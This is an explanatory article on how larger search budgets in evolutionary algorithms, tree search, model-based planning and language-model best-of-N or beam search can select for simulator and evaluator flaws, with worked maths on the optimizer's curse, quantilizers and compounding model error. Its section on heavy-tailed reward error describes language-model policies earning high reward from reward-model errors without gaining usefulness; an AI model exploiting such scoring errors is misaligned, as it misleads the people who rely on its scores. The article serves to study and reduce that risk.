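# Search budget and the exploitation of simulator flaws, from evolutionary algorithms and game-playing programs to language models

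## How search, simulators and search budgets work

A search program solves a problem by generating possible solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. Such programs choose moves in chess and Go, tune robot controllers, and select among answers that a language model has drafted. Trying every possibility for real would take too long or break too much equipment, so the program usually relies on a simulator. A simulator is software that predicts what would happen if a solution were carried out, and it can be written by hand or learned from data. Board games have exact rules, so their simulators can be exact. Most other simulators differ from reality somewhere, and sometimes the top-scoring solution scores well because of that difference, as when a gait that is fast in simulation makes the real robot fall over.

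A program that tests a million gaits is more likely to find a good one than a program that tests a hundred, but it is also more likely to find one that scores well only because of a mistake in the simulator. The overall effect of extra computation is therefore not obvious. Researchers in evolutionary computation, game playing and robot control have all faced this question, and it has come up again now that developers have language models write many answers and keep the best.

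The designers of a small four-legged robot might want a gait that carries it as far as possible in ten seconds. Any search for that gait has three parts. A proposal distribution generates candidate gaits, perhaps by changing an earlier gait at random. An evaluator scores each candidate, here by running it in a physics simulator and measuring the distance the robot travels. A selection rule decides which candidates survive, or which one the robot will use. The search budget is the amount of computation the whole search may use.

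Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, similarly describe language-model search as a proposer and a verifier. They compare the pair with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical method that also combines a simple source of guesses with a score function. The selection rule is a separate item in the list because two searches with the same proposer and verifier can still select different candidates.

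The score only estimates the candidate's true value, which is how far the real robot would walk. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the real quality of an answer and r̂ for the program's estimate of it. The program relies on r̂ because r* is usually unavailable during the search.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy treats the gait as a list of numbers, for instance the weights of a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested a very plain version from the 1970s on Atari video games. Applied to the robot, it runs as follows:

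1. Start from one parent, a list of numbers θ.
2. Mutate: make λ offspring, each equal to θ plus random noise. A step size σ sets how large the noise is.
3. Score: run every offspring in the simulator for ten seconds and record the distance.
4. Recombine: sort the offspring by score, take the best μ, and make their weighted mean the next parent. Then go back to step 2.

The offspring ranked in place i gets a weight proportional to ln(μ + 0.5) − ln(i), where μ is the number of parents. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 798 offspring and 50 parents, which gives the top offspring about 8 percent of the total weight and the fiftieth almost none. Because only the order counts, a gait that covers an absurd distance through a fault in the simulator gets the same 8 percent as a gait that wins by a centimetre, so one freak result moves the search only a little. A fault that many offspring can reach moves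 it further, because the next generation then starts closer to the fault.

Their networks had about 1.7 million numbers to tune. Extending training from the equivalent of one hour on 800 processors to five hours raised scores significantly in 16 of 24 comparisons and also revealed a bug in one of the games.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits problems that consist of a series of choices. Suppose the robot picks one of four leg movements every half-second. It then has four possible first moves, sixteen possible pairs of moves, and about a trillion complete gaits. MCTS builds only a small part of the tree of possible move sequences, one position at a time. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) sets out the steps of UCT, the most widely used variant.

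In the selection step, the program starts at the robot's current position and walks down the tree. At each level it takes the move with the highest value of the UCB1 formula:

average score of the move + c × √( ln(visits to the current position) / visits to the move )

The first term favours moves that have done well so far, the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them. With c = 1 and 100 visits so far, a move that averages 0.6 over 80 visits scores 0.84, while a move that averages 0.5 over 20 visits scores 0.98. The program simulates the second move next, despite its lower average, because it has tried that move less often.

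The evaluation step begins when the walk reaches a position outside the tree. The program adds the position and estimates its value by playing random moves to the end, applying a hand-written rule, or using a neural network that predicts the final result. If the ten seconds are already over, the program uses the actual result instead. In the last step, backup, the program includes the estimate or result in the running average of every position along the path and adds one to each visit count. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, treats adding a position as a separate phase called expansion, but otherwise describes the same loop. Once the budget runs out, the program makes the first move with the best average.

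### Planning with a learned model

Sometimes nobody has written a simulator, and the program has to learn one. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, had simulated creatures (a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant") move at random, and trained a neural network on the recordings to predict how the body's state changes after each action. For the walking robot, their planner would repeat this cycle at every time step:

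1. Sample K random sequences of H actions each.
2. Predict where each sequence leads, feeding every predicted state back into the network as the starting point for the next prediction.
3. Add up the predicted rewards and pick the sequence with the highest total.
4. Execute only the first action of that sequence, measure where the robot really is, and plan again from there.

Engineers call the cycle model-predictive control, and they call the purely random sampling in step 1 random shooting. Random shooting is crude but still in use. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026) uses it because the planner then has no learned part apart from the model, so differences in performance reflect the model's accuracy.

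In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues replaced random shooting with the cross-entropy method, which samples close to action sequences that have already scored well. As *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains, the program draws a batch of sequences, scores them under the model, fits a new bell curve to the best few and draws the next batch from that curve. The program therefore runs something much like an evolution strategy at every time step, and the sequences it draws shift towards whatever the model scores highly, whether or not the model is right.

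### Best-of-N and beam search

With a language model, the candidates are pieces of text, which could be control programs for the robot's legs. In best-of-N, the model would write N programs independently, and the designers would run each in the simulator and keep the one that moves the robot farthest.

Snell and colleagues worked on competition mathematics, where there is no simulator to run. Their evaluator was a learned verifier, a network trained to predict whether a solution is on its way to the right answer. They also changed the selection rule. The program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so a single overrated solution can lose to several moderately rated ones with the same answer.

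Beam search scores answers before they are finished. If the language model writes the gait as a plan, with one leg movement per line, a verifier can rate the plan while it is incomplete. In Snell and colleagues' version, with N = 16 and a beam width of M = 4, the model writes 16 first lines. The program keeps the N/M = 4 that the verifier rates highest, and the model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the plans are complete or 40 rounds have passed, and the program then picks a winner from the final 16. Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, in which the model writes up to k further steps before the verifier scores the current one.

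Other versions score unfinished text differently. He and colleagues analyse one that ranks partial answers by the probability the language model assigns them and uses a separate reward model only at the end. In either version, the program discards most beginnings early and never returns to them, however accurate the later scoring is.

### What a larger budget buys

"More search" can therefore mean quite different things.

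| Procedure | One candidate | Ways to spend more |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | A full set of controller settings | More offspring per generation; more generations |
| MCTS | A next move, judged by the positions that follow it | More simulations; a deeper tree |
| Planning with a learned model | A sequence of H actions | More sequences (K); a longer horizon (H); more rounds of refitting |
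| Best-of-N | A complete answer | More answers (N) |
| Beam search | A partial answer | More beams (N); more lookahead steps (k) |

Drawing more candidates from the same proposal distribution gives scoring errors more chances to put a bad candidate on top. The top scorer's tendency to be overrated is called the optimizer's curse. Running more generations or rounds of refitting also shifts the proposal distribution towards high-scoring candidates. Searching deeper relies more on the simulator, because each prediction builds on the one before it.

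Experiments often change several of these at once. When an evolution strategy runs for five hours instead of one, it goes through more generations with the same number of offspring in each, so little else changes. In MCTS, more simulations usually also mean a deeper tree. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two for MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans by tree search in a model it has learned. They limited the depth to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. In other runs they varied the number of simulations or replaced the learned model with the true simulator. Researchers need a design like this to tell whether the number of simulations, the depth or the model caused a failure.

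Search budgets from different papers can rarely be compared as bare numbers, because the units differ. Snell and colleagues count lookahead search with N beams and k lookahead steps as N × (k + 1) samples, so a search with 64 beams and three lookahead steps uses the same budget as best-of-N with 256 answers. The budget used by He and colleagues is instead the number of requests for a next token.

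### Four kinds of flaw

A high score can be wrong for largely unrelated reasons, and the walking robot illustrates all of them.

The simulator may model the dynamics incorrectly. For example, its floor might grip a foot equally well at any speed. The search could then find a gait in which paddling the legs very fast moves the robot forward quickly, but on a real floor the feet would slip and the robot would go nowhere. This is a simulator flaw in the strict sense, a difference between the simulator and the system it represents that changes a candidate's score. When a planner chooses a candidate because of such errors and the result falls short of the prediction, researchers call this model exploitation.

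Even when the physics is accurate, the score may omit part of the goal. Suppose the designers reward distance but don't require the robot to stay on its feet, and the best-scoring gait ends in a dive. The real robot will dive just as far as the simulated one and break its sensors. Nagabandi and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their hopper quickly managed two or three hops and then stopped improving, because a reward for forward speed alone gave the short-horizon planner too little incentive to keep it upright.

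A search that stops early needs an estimate of how an unfinished attempt will turn out, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose a planner simulates one second ahead and a neural network rates the robot's pose at the end. The network was trained on many good runs that began with a slight forward lean, and it rates a steep lean even higher. The robot would topple half a second later, which the simulator would have shown if it had run that long. Hamrick and colleagues stress that this error is distinct from an error in the dynamics, since a planner with a perfect simulator can make it too.

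Finally, the scoring program may contain a software bug. For example, a violent leg movement might make the physics calculation overflow, so the distance comes back as "not a number". If the sorting routine places that value above every real distance, the gait wins without a meaningful score.

Learned verifiers don't fit neatly into these categories. A verifier that overrates a partial solution makes the same mistake as the network that overrated the steep lean. When it overrates a finished but wrong solution, the mistake most resembles a score that omits part of the goal, because the verifier responds to features that usually accompany correct answers but can also appear in wrong ones.

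### Three questions for the evidence

A larger budget makes a search more likely to find an exploit, provided the proposal distribution can produce one. If one random gait in a thousand triggers the overflow, a search that tries ten gaits has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a gait, and a search that tries a thousand has about a 63 percent chance. A language model that writes conventional control programs might never produce the violent leg movement that random mutation finds within hours. Even when a search finds an exploit, it selects it only if the exploit outscores every candidate that doesn't use the flaw.

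When a larger search budget widens the gap between score and true value, the true value may be falling, or it may only be rising more slowly than the score. Suppose a tenfold increase in budget raises a robot's predicted distance from 6 metres to 12. If the real distance rises from 5 metres to 6, the prediction is badly inflated, but the extra search was still useful. If it falls from 5 metres to 2, the designers should have stopped earlier. Telling these cases apart requires measurements of the true value at several budgets, so a report of one spectacular exploit cannot settle the question.

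Whether more search can correct an error depends mostly on the kind of flaw. A deeper search can repair a wrong estimate of an unfinished position, because it eventually reaches the moment when the robot falls. UCT has been proved to identify the best move given enough simulations, although Nguyen and Ramanujan note a later result that in the worst case the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. No amount of search inside the same simulator will reveal that the floor is too sticky, that the score ignores falls, or that the sorting routine mishandles an overflow. Finding those flaws takes outside information, such as a trial on the real floor or a person who reads the code. Model-predictive control gets a little outside information at every step, when it measures the robot's actual position before planning again. Nagabandi and colleagues credit this replanning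 with compensating well for model errors. The correction comes from the measurement, so sampling ten times as many sequences between measurements doesn't increase it.

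## Theory: why picking the best of many candidates selects for errors

A simple model shows what happens when a search keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates. In this model, each gait has a true value V, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average gait has a value of 0. The simulator reports a score S = V + E, where the error E is drawn from the same distribution, independently of V. The errors average to zero across all gaits. The search draws N gaits at random and keeps the one with the highest S.

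### The optimizer's curse

The variances of V and E add, so S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. V and E have the same spread and are added with equal weight, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. The simulator overrates the winner by this much on average, even though it has no general tendency to overrate gaits.

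Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three projects are each worth zero, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The chosen project's estimate is therefore 0.85 too high on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best project then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts it at 0.54 when the projects lie one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they lie three apart, while the chance of choosing the best project rises from 73 to 98 percent. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation model.) The disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally good. The decision maker then loses nothing by choosing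 one over another, so how far the winner is overrated does not measure how much the decision maker loses.

The gait example also shows that a bigger search budget can increase the overestimate while still making the robot walk better. The winner's true value averages 1.09 with 10 candidates, 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.72 with 10,000. The expected true value is always half the score, so anything that raises the score raises the expected true value too.

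To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. For the gaits this means halving every score, which makes the winner's score right on average. The ranking doesn't change, though, so the robot gets the same gait as before. The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a gait with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 drops to 1.5, while a gait with a score of 2.5 and an error variance of 0.25 drops to 2.0 and overtakes it. A planner could use this to mark down long plans, whose predicted outcomes are usually less reliable than those of short ones.

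### Adding a rare bug

Now suppose the scoring program has the overflow bug described earlier. Each gait triggers it with probability p = 1 in 10,000. A gait that triggers it always wins, and its true value is −5, because the violent leg movement damages the robot. The chance that at least one of N gaits triggers the bug is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the expected true value of the winner becomes

(1 − p)^N × (true value of the ordinary winner) + (1 − (1 − p)^N) × (−5).

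| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected score, no bug | Expected true value, no bug | Chance that the bug appears | Expected true value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63.2% | −2.16 |

The expected true value peaks at about 1.83, with a little over 300 candidates. Ordinary selection has diminishing returns: the first tenfold increase in the table adds 0.69 to the ordinary winner's value, the next adds 0.52 and the last adds 0.43. But the chance of finding the bug grows almost in proportion to N while it is small. Each time a candidate that exploits the bug wins, the engineer loses about 7 points, because its true value is 5 below zero and an ordinary winner's would have been about 2 above. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds about half a point in searches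 that don't find the bug. It also raises the chance of a 7-point loss by 8.5 percentage points, which lowers the expected value by about 0.6, slightly more than the gain.

The expected true value collapses as N approaches 1/p, the average number of candidates needed to find the bug once. Beyond roughly 4,100 candidates, the search does worse than picking a gait at random, and as the budget grows without limit, the expected true value approaches −5. The more damage a single exploit does, the smaller the best budget is. If the bug produced an average gait, with a true value of 0, the best budget would be about 900 candidates instead of about 300.

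These averages mix two different outcomes. At N = 1,000, about nine searches in ten return an ordinary gait worth 2.29, and the rest return the damaging one. A team that runs the search five times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no exploit, and would then conclude that 1,000 candidates work better than 100. The median result does improve from 100 to 1,000 candidates, but the mean gets worse.

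Halving every score doesn't help here, because the gait that exploits the bug still ranks first. A Bayesian adjustment would help if it included the possibility of a bug, since the engineer would then treat an absurdly high score as evidence of a fault and lower their estimate of the gait's performance. But that requires someone to have thought of this kind of bug before the search began.

### Why the tail of the error distribution matters

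Normal errors are harmless in the first calculation because very large ones are so rare. The winner of a big search has a high total of true value plus error. When errors are normally distributed, that total is more likely to come from a fairly high true value and a fairly large error than from an enormous error alone. Under some other error distributions, an enormous error alone is the more likely source.

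Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². The largest error is then typically about 12 among 100 candidates and about 120 among 10,000, while the largest true value rises only from about 2.5 to about 3.9. In a large search, the winner is therefore almost always the candidate with the largest error. Since error and true value are independent, its true value is like that of a randomly chosen candidate. As the search grows, the winner's true value first rises and then falls back to 0. If instead no score is off by more than 1, the winner's true value is within 2 of the best candidate's, however large the search.

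Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The 1/t² error is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how this difference affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the base model it started as, measuring the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new model than under the base model. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Developers hope that the penalty keeps errors in the reward from doing much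 harm.

Kwa and colleagues show that keeping a policy close to the base model can fail to prevent it from exploiting reward errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a policy behaves like the base model 99 percent of the time but otherwise draws only from outputs with errors above 1,000. The base model produces such outputs once in a million times, so the policy's divergence from it is at most 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14 nats. Average reward rises by about 10 or more, but usefulness does not change. With normal errors, the same policy would have a divergence of about 5,000 nats, because errors above 1,000 would be vastly rarer.

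Kwa and colleagues find that when error is light-tailed, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is relaxed. This result requires some restriction on how error and usefulness are related. If every increase in error came with a loss of usefulness half as large, reward would still rise with error, and optimisation would make the model steadily worse even if the error were normally distributed. The rare bug also links error to lost usefulness, since the gait with the huge error is the one that breaks the robot. The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies exist, but does not establish whether training would find them.

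Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models with an adapted discrete optimisation method and found results consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in practice. Capping the scores would protect a penalised training run, which depends on average reward, but it would not help best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

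### Oversearching in rule learning

Machine-learning researchers met a version of this problem in the 1990s, in programs that learn rules such as "if the mushroom smells foul and its gills are narrow, it is poisonous". These programs score each candidate rule on training examples, but the rule's true value is its accuracy on new ones. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that searching more extensively for rules lowered predictive accuracy on many of the real-world datasets they tried. They proposed starting with a greedy search and widening it in rounds until a stopping criterion is met. This often gave more accurate rules than either greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

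Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, attributed both oversearching and overfitting to comparing many scores and taking the maximum. In a dataset where both classes are equally common, a worthless rule that covers 10 training examples has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all 10 right. A program that tests 1,000 such rules independently has a 62 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

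Multiple comparisons explain the inflated score, but accuracy falls only if the flukes displace something better. Suppose the program already has a rule that covers 100 examples and is right 80 percent of the time. Each worthless rule has probability p = 1/1,024 of looking perfect by chance, and such a fluke corresponds to the rare bug. If the program also considers 10 worthless rules, the expected accuracy of the rule it picks is about 79.7 percent. With 1,000, it is about 61 percent, because the program usually picks a perfect fluke.

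Jensen and Cohen discuss several remedies. A Bonferroni adjustment raises the standard of evidence as the number of comparisons grows. To keep the chance of a fluke below 5 percent among 10,000 rules, a rule would need a perfect record over 18 examples instead of 10. Randomization testing shuffles the class labels and repeats the search, which shows how high the best rule scores by chance alone. Cross-validation scores rules on examples that the search didn't use.

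Many rule learners instead use the m-estimate, which pulls a rule's success rate towards the overall share of its class, much as Smith and Winkler's adjustment pulls down a high score. With m at about 22.5, a rule with 10 successes out of 10 gets 0.65, and a rule with 90 out of 100 gets 0.83. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* shows that this only partly solves the problem, and proposes a correction that accounts for the number of comparisons.

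Later work also narrowed the original finding. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning* (2008), Janssen and Fürnkranz pointed out that the 1995 study used a single scoring formula and approximated exhaustive search with a beam of 512 rules. They tested nine formulas on 22 datasets, with searches ranging from refining one rule at a time to true exhaustive search, and measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation.

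The effect of more search depended on the formula. Accuracy rose under the odds ratio and fell under the relative cost measure, a more complex formula with a tuned parameter. Both changes were smaller than two percentage points, and the relative cost measure gave the higher accuracy throughout. When the program learned only one rule per class, exhaustive search improved accuracy under eight of the nine formulas. Under plain precision, the share of covered examples that a rule classifies correctly, accuracy rose from 64.67 to 68.55 percent.

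Janssen and Fürnkranz suggest that common formulas for scoring rules measure two things at once, how good a rule is now and how promising it is as a starting point for refinement. A formula that suits a narrow search can therefore be wrong for an exhaustive one. Oversearching does occur, but a larger budget causes it only with certain combinations of formula and search procedure.

### How far selection can move from the proposals

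A search can only select what its proposal distribution produces, and for best-of-N this gives an exact limit. Take a candidate that outscores a fraction u of everything the proposal distribution generates. Best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be the output as a single draw would. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N − 1) × log u, and for the winner log u averages −1/N. The KL divergence from the proposal distribution is therefore

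log N − (N − 1)/N,

and ties between scores can only reduce it. It comes to 3.6 nats for N = 100 and 8.2 nats for N = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in budget moves the output only 4.6 nats further.

If an output has probability p under the proposal distribution, best-of-N returns it with probability at most N × p. If a language model writes a certain exploit once in a trillion programs, a search through a million programs returns it at most once in a million runs on average. A search through a few hundred programs will probably find an exploit that the model writes once in a hundred.

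Repeated mutation and selection has no such fixed limit, because each generation starts where the last one ended. Suppose a controller has one setting that exploits a sticky floor, and the score rises steadily with that setting. Mutation adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, and the search keeps the best of 10 offspring per generation. The setting moves about 1.54σ per generation, or about 154σ in 100 generations. Best-of-N with the same total of 1,000 candidates, all drawn around the original controller, moves it about 3.2σ. The KL divergence from the original offspring distribution is nearly 12,000 nats after the 100 generations, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

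This advantage depends on scores rising as candidates get closer to the flaw. If only one exact combination of settings triggers a bug, and nearby combinations score no better than usual, selection cannot guide later generations toward it, and the search can find it only by chance.

The effects of selection also add up in beam search with a language model. A simple version might generate four candidates for each line of a 40-line plan and keep the best one each time. Each choice can add at most log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, of divergence from the model's original distribution, so the whole plan can diverge by up to about 25 nats. Choosing the best of four complete plans also requires generating 160 lines, but it allows a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Best-of-N would need about 200 billion complete plans to allow 25 nats.

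### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a selection rule on this kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of a program that maximises stock-market winnings and might cause a crash in the process, because its objective doesn't account for crashes. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions in a base distribution by their scores and picks at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the top 10 percent. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

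Restricting the choice to the top fraction q of the base distribution makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore also at most 1/q times what it was. This safety guarantee holds for every such cost, including those nobody has thought of or written into the score.

In the gait example, a quantilizer could draw 10,000 candidates and pick one at random from the top 100. The bug turns up once per search on average, but the quantilizer selects it only 1 percent of the time, whereas a search that takes the top scorer selects it 63 percent of the time. The quantilizer's expected true value is about 1.82, compared with −2.16 for taking the top scorer. The drawback is that the quantilizer gains very little from extra computation. Without any bug, it would get about 1.88 from those 10,000 candidates, while taking the top scorer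 would get 2.72.

The guarantee is weak if the harmful action is already common under the base distribution. If one gait in 200 triggered the bug, half of the top 1 percent would be exploits. Random computer programs make a particularly poor base distribution. A specific sequence of 20 bits turns up about once in a million random strings, so a quantilizer with q set to one in a million could select any plan that takes 20 bits to specify, including harmful ones.

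Designers can choose both the base distribution and q, the top-scoring fraction from which an action is drawn at random. They might use recorded human actions, whose rate of harm people already tolerate, and set q so that 1/q times that rate is still acceptable. If one candidate in 200 is an exploit and q = 0.1, the chance of selecting it falls to 5 percent. This works only if designers can establish an upper limit on the harm in the base distribution, which is hard for harms too rare to appear in the records.

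Designers must also apply the rule to whole plans, because a quantilizer that chooses each of T steps separately can make a harmful sequence up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion.

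## Theory: why planning further ahead needs a more accurate model

In the examples so far, each gait's score had a single random error. A planner that uses a learned model calculates a score from a chain of predictions, so the error in the score depends on both how far ahead the planner looks and how accurate the model is.

### How one-step errors accumulate

Suppose a model predicts the walking robot's position after each leg movement, and each prediction adds an error of at most 1 millimetre. From the second step on, the model also starts from a slightly wrong position. If the robot's dynamics multiply any difference in starting position by at most L per step, the error after H steps is at most

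1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) = (L^H − 1)/(L − 1) millimetres.

With L = 1.2, this limit is 26 millimetres after 10 steps and 187 after 20. With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 2 millimetres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar growth formula for the compounding-error problem.

Whether errors multiply depends on the system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on a simple simulated system whose stability they could set directly. When the system was stable, the prediction error soon levelled off. As the system approached instability, predictions quickly got worse, and when it was unstable, the error grew too fast to plot. Walking robots are hard to predict because they have to balance and because a tiny difference in height determines whether a foot touches the ground. *A Definition and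 Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such sudden changes at contact among the reasons long predictions remain unreliable.

A model can also be wrong about probabilities, and how much this changes a score depends on how the planner adds up rewards over time. Many planners multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A robot that earns 1 point per step forever then has a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon, h. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and rewards far beyond it add little to the total.

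Now suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. The real robot never falls, but in the model it has a 1 percent chance of falling for good at each step. The modeled robot therefore has a 90 percent chance of still being upright after 10 steps and a 37 percent chance after 100. With an effective horizon of 10, the robot's value is 9.2 in the model, compared with the true value of 10. With a horizon of 100, it is 50 in the model, compared with the true value of 100. Making the horizon ten times as long makes the error about sixty times as large.

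Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that this is the worst case. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. If the model has the rewards right and they lie between 0 and 1, its error about the value of any policy is at most

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The older version of this result, the simulation lemma, gives h(h − 1)d, which is nearly the same when the error is small. This expression grows with the square of the horizon because a plan ten times as long has ten times as many chances to go wrong and about ten times as much reward to lose afterwards. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives the same kind of growth for plans of a fixed length H, with H(H − 1)/2 in place of h(h − 1).

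### Why a shorter horizon can work better

An error in a predicted value does harm only if it changes what the robot does. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies which horizon gives the best real behaviour when the model is estimated from limited data. It distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the problem and determines how good a policy really is, from the planning discount factor, which engineers can lower in the planner to shorten its horizon. With an accurate model, lowering the planning discount factor saves computation but can produce a worse policy. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines that loss separately. With an estimated model, lowering the planning discount factor can also produce a better policy.

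The explanation counts the set of policies that could be optimal under some possible dynamics, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. When the discount factor γ is 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so the dynamics don't matter and only one policy can be optimal, barring ties. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. For γ close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the highest reward is available in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

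A planner with a longer horizon therefore chooses among more policies using the same data, much as a rule learner with a wider search chooses among more rules. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting. As they raised γ, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true problem it improved at first and then got worse.

They also prove a limit on how much value the planner loses. Let h be the planning horizon, h_eval the evaluation horizon, and n the number of times the data show each action in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − p the loss is at most

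(h_eval − h) + 2h² × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/p) / (2n) ),

where |Π| is the number of policies on the list. The first part shrinks as the planner looks further ahead, and the second part grows. More data reduce the second part, so the best horizon gets longer. The formula is too pessimistic to set a horizon in practice, though. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95 percent confidence, it favours a horizon of 10 steps only when n reaches roughly 10,000.

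Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible states, and the evaluation discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. For each problem they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs of ten random actions. They estimated a model from each dataset, solved it exactly with planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well the resulting policies performed in the true problem.

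The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every problem. The horizons were probably this short partly because, in these random problems, a few jumps between states erase most of the effect of an early action. No fixed discount factor did best at every dataset size, but choosing it by cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each size.

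Another test used UCT, the tree search described earlier, with an exact simulator of RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Even with an exact simulator, a limited number of simulations gives only a rough estimate of each move's value. Jiang and colleagues ran 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations and varied the depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth earned the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

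Shortening the horizon is one of several ways to keep a planner from overfitting to errors in its model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same rise and fall in performance when it varied how random or complex the policies could be. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that planning with a shorter horizon amounts to blending the estimated dynamics with a fixed alternative, much like Smith and Winkler's adjustment of estimates.

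### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by ranking alone. Two models are exploitable if, for some policies A and B, one model gives A the higher value and the other gives B the higher value. One of the two models can be the real dynamics. Model exploitation usually means that the chosen plan performs worse than the model predicted. If a simulator overestimates the distance every gait covers by 2 metres, the chosen gait will fall short of its prediction, but the simulator is not exploitable in the paper's sense because it ranks the gaits correctly.

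The paper's main theorem states that on any policy set containing an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. Each of these conditions excludes something:

- **Open subset.** Policies here can be random, with a probability for each action in each state. The set must contain some policy together with all policies whose probabilities are close enough to it. This excludes a finite list, such as 1,000 fixed controllers. It does not exclude a set restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in a given state.
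- **Non-trivial.** This excludes a model that gives every policy the same value. Such a model ranks nothing, so it cannot rank anything in the wrong order.
- **Non-equivalent.** This excludes pairs of models that rank all policies identically. For example, a model might predict that the robot falls to the left when it really falls to the right. If the robot can't get up and earns nothing on either side, the mistake never affects a ranking.

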